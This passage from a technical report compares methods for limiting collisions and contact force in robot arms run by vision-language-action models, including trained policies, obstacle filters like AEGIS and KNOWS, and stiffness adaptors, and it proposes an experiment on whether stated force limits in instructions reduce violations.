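For example, suppose a trial's reward is one standard deviation above the group's average, but its cost is two standard deviations above. With a cost weight of 0.2, the trial's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. With a cost weight of 0.6, the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat it.

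The cost of a trial is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If the probability of contact with the obstacle is 100% at one step and 2% at every other step, the cost is about 0.08. With the same 2% elsewhere, contact has to last at least three steps for the cost to exceed 0.2. A hard knock can be shorter than a gentle touch, so the more dangerous event may have the lower cost.

*SafeDojo* compares the method with others built on the same VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. In simulation, a Panda arm moved household objects such as bowls and cartons past obstacles. On hardware, Franka arms performed five similar tasks with a box in the way, with ten trials per task. The first column below averages the published results for the 16 simulated tasks:

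| Method | Trials without collision, simulation | Tasks completed, simulation | Completed without collision, simulation | Tasks completed, hardware | Completed without collision, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18% | 16% |
| WoVR, a world model without a safety cost | 59.5% | 50.6% | 37.6% | 66% | 22% |
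| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, SafeDojo led SafeVLA by eight percentage points in safe success, mainly because it completed more tasks. It avoided collisions barely more often. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions not used in training, its lead in safe success shrank to 0.12 points, or about one trial in 800.

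The difference was more striking on hardware, where WoVR completed 33 of 50 trials but hit the box in 22 of those 33. SafeDojo completed 38 and hit the box in three. Learning from predicted collisions evidently changed how the real arm moved, although the researchers advise caution because there were so few trials. The robot's training included no unsafe real trials, only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

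Safety training can also lower task success. On the longest simulated tasks in the comparison, SafeVLA's training lowered it from 45% to 38%. SafeDojo's training left it at 45%, but SafeDojo's results depended heavily on the starting value of the safety weight. On one task, safe success was 38% at a weight of 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

None of this tests contact force. In one hardware task, the robot put a slice of bread into a toaster, but the safety measure recorded only whether it touched the box. The robot could have crushed the bread against the toaster and the measure would not have changed. The researchers acknowledge that their collision labels leave out contact force, and that a robot that stays within the budget in predicted video may still exceed it in use.

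### ForceRFT trains on contact but sets no limit

*ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the tasks closest to those in this report. Its experiments used a real Franka arm to insert a plug, fit a ring over a peg and wipe text off a whiteboard, all of which require sustained contact.

The base model is SmolVLA, a small VLA, with force readings added to its inputs. It was trained on 50 demonstrations per task and then frozen. A second network, the residual policy, then learned to adjust the base model's position commands about ten times a second. It receives the arm's state, the intended movement, the current wrench and its recent change. It can shift a command by at most 1 mm along each axis and 0.5 degrees about each.

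The residual policy starts with no correction and learns in two ways over 30 minutes per task. It imitates a person who takes over when the robot goes wrong, and it learns from the robot's own successes and failures. If a person rescues a trial, the robot's earlier actions receive no credit for the success. The researchers then ran 30 trials of each version without human help:

| Version | Plug | Ring | Wiping |
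|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA without force readings | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| SmolVLA with force readings | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Corrections learned only from the person | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| ForceRFT | 25 | 27 | 11 |

Each addition helped in all three tasks, although the gain from the last one was small enough in any single task to be due to chance. When the residual policy received no force readings, successes on the plug task fell from 25 to 19, even though the frozen model still received them. Fresh force readings during a chunk therefore seem to help.

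But these results measure task success, not safety. The reward depends only on completing the task, and Wang and colleagues report no peak forces or violation counts. They do count an automatic protective stop as a failure, which is their closest measure of safety. None of the eight failed trials with the plug and ring ended in a protective stop, which rules out the most extreme loads but not damage to a delicate part.

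The 1 mm cap gives some protection, but how much depends on the controller's stiffness. Against a rigid surface, a 1 mm correction adds at most 0.5 N along one axis at a stiffness of 500 N/m, but 20 N at 20,000 N/m. The cap also limits only the correction, so the frozen model can still place its setpoint far behind the surface.

### Collision evidence and force evidence

Put side by side, the four methods leave a gap exactly where contact-rich tasks need evidence:

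| Method | What the safety cost measured | Where tested | Sustained contact | Force limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | Collisions and disturbed or dangerous objects | Simulation | No | No |
| ShieldVLA | Estimated nearness, collisions and disturbed objects | Simulation | No | No |
| SafeDojo | Predicted probability of touching an obstacle | Simulation and hardware | No | No |
| ForceRFT | No safety cost | Hardware | Yes | No |

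All three methods with a safety cost treat contact as something to avoid, except when grasping or placing objects. The only method tested in sustained contact has no safety cost. The table therefore contains no evidence that training can keep a VLA within a force limit.

The collision methods would not work unchanged on contact tasks. ShieldVLA's questions produce the highest danger score when an object fills the camera's view and the robot is touching it, which is normal for a robot wiping a table. A vision-language model could perhaps judge whether the robot is touching the right thing, but not how hard it is pressing on a rigid surface. SafeDojo's world model predicts images, and for contact tasks it would have to predict force as well.

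A cost for excess force would be easier to define in a physics simulator, where constrained training could apply FORGE's force penalty to a VLA. The VLA would also need force readings, and the trained model would inherit the simulator's errors in modeling contact.

### Fewer interruptions, but no bound on one contact

The best argument for training is that the policy can plan around a hazard from the start, whereas a filter acts only once the policy proposes something unsafe. In the SafeDojo tests, AEGIS kept more simulated trials free of collisions than any trained policy in the table, but it completed only half as many tasks as SafeDojo. In Tayal and Nambi's home navigation test, a filter based on a barrier function had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 versus 1.44) but a much lower success rate (24% versus 68%). The teams that trained the policies ran both comparisons and may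 have tuned the filters less carefully. Still, a robot that a filter keeps stopping is of little use, and its owner may be tempted to switch the filter off.

Training also adds no computation when the robot is working. ShieldVLA, for example, needs neither its critic nor its scoring model after training.

*VLSA* (2025), which introduces AEGIS, objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective. Once training ends, nothing checks the model's next action against a physical limit. As in the earlier example of the 20 kinds of socket, a VLA could meet its budget on average and still damage every connector of one kind. A cost proportional to the excess force would discourage the largest forces but not rule them out.

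The cap on the distance between tool and setpoint, by contrast, limits the steady contact force on every insertion. Training can make the cap take effect less often, but that does not justify removing the cap.

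## Can a separate safety layer protect a pretrained robot model during contact?

A developer can add a separate safety layer that limits what the robot does with a VLA's output, without retraining the VLA. How well this works in contact depends on where the layer gets its limits. A force limit that an engineer has fixed in the controller applies whatever the model outputs, but one based on the model's scene estimate can fail when the model does.

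### Plan, parameterise, enforce

Zhang and colleagues describe a three-stage design that recent safe VLA systems tend to share:

1. **Plan.** A large model turns the instruction and camera images into a rough sequence of steps and a set of rules that a program can check. Examples are a force limit for a cable, a no-touch label for a painted surface and a speed limit near a person.
2. **Parameterise.** Mid-level skills turn each step into target poses, forces and stiffnesses within set ranges.
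3. **Enforce.** A fast filter, such as one based on a control barrier function, checks every command and changes any that would break a limit.

The large model lets people state limits in ordinary language, but Zhang and colleagues warn that current systems only partly succeed in turning those words into correct physical limits.

### When the model mistakes a cup for the table

The survey illustrates the design with a robot that must wipe a table without pressing on a cup. The planning model fails to outline the cup and treats it as part of the table. Wiping the table is permitted, so checking the plan's wording does not reveal the error. It becomes detectable only when the robot drives its setpoint into the cup and the force rises.

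According to Zhang and colleagues, the enforcing stage would catch this, because a barrier would react at both the no-touch boundary and the force limit. But the no-touch boundary comes from the outline that the model failed to draw, so there would be no boundary around the cup. Only limits that do not depend on recognising the cup still apply:

| Limit | Who or what sets it | Effect after the mistake |
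|---|---|---|
| No-touch zone around the cup | Planning model | None, since the zone does not exist |
| 2 N limit for fragile objects | Engineer, but the model decides where it applies | None |
| Lower stiffness near fragile objects | Engineer, but the model decides where it applies | None |
| 15 N limit for the whole task | Engineer | Still applies |
| Cap on the distance from tool to setpoint | Engineer | Still applies |
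| Speed limit for the whole task | Engineer | Still applies |

If a robot lowers a sponge toward a tabletop with a stiffness of 500 N/m and the rim of a cup stops it 10 cm early, the sponge would press on the cup with 50 N. Limiting the setpoint to 3 cm beyond the sponge's actual position reduces the force to 15 N, which may keep the cup from breaking.

If the sponge instead hits the cup from the side, the same limits offer little protection. An empty 200 g cup with a 6 cm base tips over when pushed with about 0.7 N at 8 cm above the table, unless it slides first. A 15 N limit suited to wiping is about twenty times that force, too high to prevent tipping. A depth camera that flags anything rising above the tabletop would help more, because it could detect the cup without identifying it.

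### CompliantVLA-adaptor lets a model choose the stiffness

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, apply a version of this design to contact force. Their system leaves the VLA's movements alone and replaces the controller beneath it. It works at three speeds:

- About once a second, a vision-language model such as ChatGPT-4o-mini receives two camera images, the instruction and the force readings. It decides whether the robot is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and proposes a stiffness for each of three directions.
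- About three times a second, the VLA outputs a new chunk of movements.
- A thousand times a second, an impedance controller follows those movements and reduces the proposed stiffness if the force is too high.

The prompt asks for the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact. It also asks for less stiffness along the direction of movement than across it, so that a peg stays aligned but gives way when it meets resistance. The controller then calculates

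K = α·K_proposed, with α between 0.2 and 1

and lowers α when the force passes a threshold. A mistaken proposal of 1,000 N/m can therefore fall to 200 N/m before the vision-language model runs again.

#### Results in simulation and on hardware

The researchers tested the adaptor on eight simulated tasks: inserting a peg, fitting a piece into its slot, taking a bowl out of a drawer, opening a drawer, putting a bowl in a drawer, pushing a plate, closing a drawer on a bowl and closing a microwave on a mug. They added it to three VLAs, RDT-1B, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and compared each with the same model using its usual position-based controller. A trial failed if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row.

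With the adaptor, average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, but more than four in five trials still failed. Success improved on seven of the eight tasks, and the best result for any model and task rose from 54% to 76%.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues report fewer force violations but give no counts, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The rule of three readings in a row can also miss short impacts. In the wall example, the force stays above 30 N for about 16 milliseconds. The rule would catch this impact at 1,000 readings a second but not at 100.

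The comparison also does not show whether the vision-language model helped. The adaptor made the robot less stiff and used the model to set the stiffness, while the baselines did neither. A controller with a fixed, moderate stiffness might have achieved much of the same improvement.

In hardware tests, a Franka arm running π0.5, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard. The system set the stiffness to 400–600 N/m for wiping and 800–1,000 N/m for pushing. The published force curves are smooth and stay within the limit. The tests included no comparison without the adaptor, and the paper reports no success rate for these tasks.

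A later test by another team was less favourable. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the adaptor's method on six simulated tasks, two of them ordinary pick-and-place. It succeeded in 26 of 60 trials, compared with 28 for π0.5 alone, and its typical peak force was 9.6 N, compared with 7.8 N. The team was testing a competing method and may have tuned the adaptor less carefully, but the results give no sign that it reliably lowers force on new tasks.

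#### Does it bound the force?

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* contains no proof of a force limit, and the formula does not imply one. Reducing the stiffness to a fifth reduces the spring's force to a fifth, but the result still depends on how far away the VLA places the setpoint:

| Setpoint beyond a rigid surface | Force at 1,000 N/m | Force at 200 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 30 N | 6 N |
| 10 cm | 100 N | 20 N |
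| 20 cm | 200 N | 40 N |

At the lowest stiffness in this example, capping the setpoint's distance at 15 cm would keep a steady push within 30 N, but the method has no such cap. The method also reacts only once the force is high, so it does little about the first impact.

The paper also does not prove passivity. When the force drops, α and the stiffness rise again, which adds energy if the tool is away from its setpoint. The method has no energy tank to block the increase. The vision-language model can cause the same problem. If it classifies the robot as retreating too early, it raises the stiffness while the setpoint is still behind the surface, and the robot presses harder.

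### A force limit beneath a general-purpose model

*Contact Harness* provides more direct evidence that a fast lower layer reduces force. It uses a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra in most tests, rather than a VLA. The model takes written task instructions, images and force readings as input and commands short movements. Each decision takes seconds, so a separate controller handles contact in the meantime. The controller splits each movement into small steps and checks the force before each one. If the force along an axis exceeds a soft limit, it drops any part of the step that would increase the load along that axis.

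Shan and colleagues removed one component at a time in four simulated contact tasks, with ten runs per task:

| Version | Success | Typical peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95% | 9.7 N |
| Model cannot see the force readings | 82.5% | 8.5 N |
| No written task instructions | 42.5% | 5.6 N |
| No compliance and no soft limit | 62.5% | 28.6 N |

Removing the lower layer nearly tripled the force, and no other removal raised it. Removing the written instructions greatly reduced success but also lowered the force, perhaps because a robot without instructions for finishing an insertion pushes less. The experiment removed compliance and the soft limit together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The force measure also leaves out peaks shorter than 0.2 seconds, including impacts like the one in the wall example.

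On a real arm, the complete system fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors across 15 types. The median peak force for each type was between 15 and 24 N. Shan and colleagues did not use the real arm to repeat the comparison without the lower layer.

The model can change the soft limit, for example by raising it to push a connector fully into place, so the limit is not fully independent of the model. The rule also only prevents the controller from adding load. It does not make the tool retreat if the force is already too high.

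### AEGIS keeps the gripper away from an obstacle

Most safety layers for VLAs limit position instead of force. AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points.
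3. The software discards the outermost 20% of the points as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it.
4. A control barrier function keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper, changing the VLA's command as little as possible.

The filter calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, so it hardly slows the robot.

The researchers prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the model has identified it correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The third step can break the second condition. If the outermost points are part of a mug's handle rather than sensor errors, the handle may stick out of the ellipsoid, in which case the proof no longer applies.

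To test AEGIS, they built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 household tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the robot's path. With 50 trials per version, this gives 1,600 trials. The base model was π0.5:

| Task group | Trials without collision, π0.5 → AEGIS | Tasks completed, π0.5 → AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
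| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| **Mean** | **17.1% → 68.9%** | **57.8% → 67.5%** |

AEGIS made collisions much rarer, but they still occurred in nearly a third of trials. *VLSA* attributes these mainly to the perception steps, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged an obstacle's position or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something. Tests on a real Franka arm covered two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each, but *VLSA* presents them as video comparisons without trial counts.

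### Reading the target from the model's attention

AEGIS identifies its obstacle once, at the start, because vision-language models are slow. If the obstacle moves, the filter still uses its old position. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a faster filter, KNOWS, which takes the information about the obstacle from inside the VLA.

A VLA contains many attention heads, small components that weight parts of the image by their relevance to the next action. Park and colleagues found that one head in π0.5 consistently gives the most weight to the object that the robot is about to approach. KNOWS reads this head at every step and treats that object as the target and every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most weight, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds,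 just under the 50 milliseconds between commands at 20 commands a second.

The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that fixes its obstacle at the start, as AEGIS does. They gave this second filter the obstacle's true position and shape from the simulator, so it could not make AEGIS's initial perception errors. The table averages their results over the four task groups:

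| Obstacle | Filter | Trials with a collision | Completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | None | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| | Fixed at start | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| In the path | None | 77% | 58% | 20% |
| | Fixed at start | 24% | 68% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 31% | 71% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| | Fixed at start | 71% | 64% | 26% |
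| | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

KNOWS performed slightly worse than the fixed filter when the obstacles stood still but far better when they moved. All the tests were in simulation. Park and colleagues simplify the barrier condition and describe the result as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

In the cup example, KNOWS has an advantage over AEGIS because it protects every tracked object by default, so no model has to identify the cup as a hazard. But KNOWS identifies the target using an attention head in the same VLA that chooses the movement. If the VLA mistakes the cup for the target and moves toward it, the attention head may also point to the cup, and the filter would then stop protecting it. In one set of 80 long trials, the head gave the correct object less weight early in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. A monitor could use this difference to stop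 the robot, though Park and colleagues did not test one.

### When the robot has to touch the object

An obstacle filter determines which objects the robot may touch, but not how hard it may press on them. KNOWS removes the target from its list of obstacles, and AEGIS applies its constraint only to the one obstacle its model has named. Neither filter limits the contact force when a robot wipes a table or pushes a plug into a socket. Treating the socket as an obstacle would prevent the robot from inserting the plug.

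AEGIS may also fail to protect people from a tool the robot is holding, because it represents the gripper by an ellipsoid of fixed size, extending 6 to 12 cm from its centre. A long knife would reach beyond the ellipsoid, so the blade could touch a person's hand even while the filter kept the gripper clear of it. Later filters, including *VLPSA* (2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), aim to protect more of the arm, but wider coverage does not by itself limit the force on an object that the robot is meant to touch.

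KNOWS stops all movement if it finds no safe command, which is sensible in free space but not while the robot is pressing on someone.

### Does asking a robot to be gentle reduce the force?

Zhang and colleagues state that they know of no published study showing that a force limit in the instruction, such as "do not exceed 5 N", by itself reduces measured force violations on real hardware. Studies that report safer behaviour usually judge the plan, or use a controller that would limit the force whatever the instruction said.

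*Tactile-VLA* (2025) comes closest to a counterexample. Its model learned to apply different forces for "softly" (0.51 N) and "hard" (2.57 N) when inserting a USB plug. Its training for inserting a charger included movements but no words about force, yet the model still applied more force for "hard" (9.13 N) than for "softly" (4.68 N).

Words such as "softly" and "hard" clearly changed how much force the robot applied, and the effect carried over to a new task. But the words did not cap the force, since "softly" on the charger produced nearly twice the force of "hard" on the USB plug. The figures measure applied force, not how often the robot exceeded a stated limit.

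Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, studied the same question in simulation with a gripper that had touch sensors. The model learned from grasps labelled "firmly" or "tightly" and from others, made at a tenth of the gripper stiffness, labelled "gently" or "softly":

| Instruction | Average grip force | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "Firmly" or "tightly" | 32.4 N | 86% |
| "Gently" or "softly" | 3.7 N | 52% |
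| "Lightly", not used in training | 14.5 N | 61% |
| "Forcefully", not used in training | 18.1 N | 64% |

"Lightly" produced almost four times the force of "gently", although the two words mean much the same to most people. Force also spiked with the trained words. With "gently", the highest 5% of force readings in a trial averaged 11.4 N.

The effect also depended on more than language. The model used touch input to choose a target force, and a fixed controller adjusted the grip to reach it. A version with neither touch input nor force commands gripped almost equally hard whether told to be gentle (34.6 N) or firm (35.8 N).

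Other recent work is similar. *Opt2VLA* (2026) assigns "gently", "firmly" and "strongly" to fixed force ranges, trains on simulated data and relies on a force-aware controller. *Tacinf* (2026) tests its force-related instructions mainly on the simulated Tabero benchmark. None of these results refutes the survey's claim. They show that a model can learn a few words for force if it can also command force, which is useful but different from obeying a limit in newtons.

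### An experiment that would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether language reduces violations when the lower safety layer stays the same or is absent. A suitable experiment would use one VLA on one real arm, with a task such as plug insertion, and combine three instructions with two controllers:

| Instruction | Force limiter on | Force limiter off |
|---|---|---|
| "Insert the plug" | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
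| "Insert the plug and do not exceed 5 N" | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
| "Insert the plug", with an irrelevant sentence of similar length | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

The irrelevant sentence serves as a control because any unfamiliar wording might make a VLA move more slowly or hesitantly, which would reduce the force whatever the wording means. Fewer violations under the 5 N instruction than under both other instructions, with the limiter off, would show that language alone has an effect. Repeating the comparison with the limiter on would show whether language makes the limiter intervene less often.

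The researchers would need to use expendable parts and set an emergency stop well above 5 N, so that it protects the arm without masking violations of the 5 N limit. They should choose a plug that can be inserted with less than 5 N, record the force about 1,000 times a second without smoothing, and separately count successes, violations, and successes without a violation. Repeating the test with other limits, such as 10 and 20 N, would show whether the robot adjusts its force to the stated limit or merely uses less force whenever the instruction mentions force.

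The experiment would need about 120 trials per condition, or 720 in all, to detect a fall in the violation rate from 30% to 15% with 80% power. At a minute each, the trials would take 12 hours of robot time.

### What protection costs

A filter can improve task success by preventing accidents that would ruin the task. In the SafeLIBERO tests, unfiltered robots often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, which helps explain why AEGIS completed more tasks on average. However, AEGIS completed fewer of the longer tasks than the unfiltered robots did. The researchers observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA then behaved erratically. KNOWS also completed fewer long tasks than the unfiltered model at all three obstacle levels.

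The result also depends on the model and tasks. In SafeDojo's simulated tests with OpenVLA-OFT, adding AEGIS lowered task completion. A filter that helped one VLA therefore may not help another without further training.

Force limits restrict a robot more directly, because some tasks need a minimum force. In Shan and colleagues' simulated insertion task, the peg moves past a depth of 3 mm only under a sustained push of more than 15 N, so a robot limited to 10 N would always fail, however good its model. The empty cup in the earlier example tips over at less than 1 N, so no single limit suits both objects.

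The engineer could combine the two kinds of limit by setting a maximum force for the task and letting the model choose lower limits. For the peg, the maximum might be 20 N. If the model mistakes the socket for something fragile, it sets the limit too low and the insertion fails, which wastes time but breaks nothing. If it mistakes a cup for part of the table, the robot can still press on the cup with up to 20 N, so the maximum alone does not make it safe to leave the cup there. The engineer would have to clear the area first, or keep the robot away from everything except the socket using measured coordinates, which do not depend on what the model recognises.
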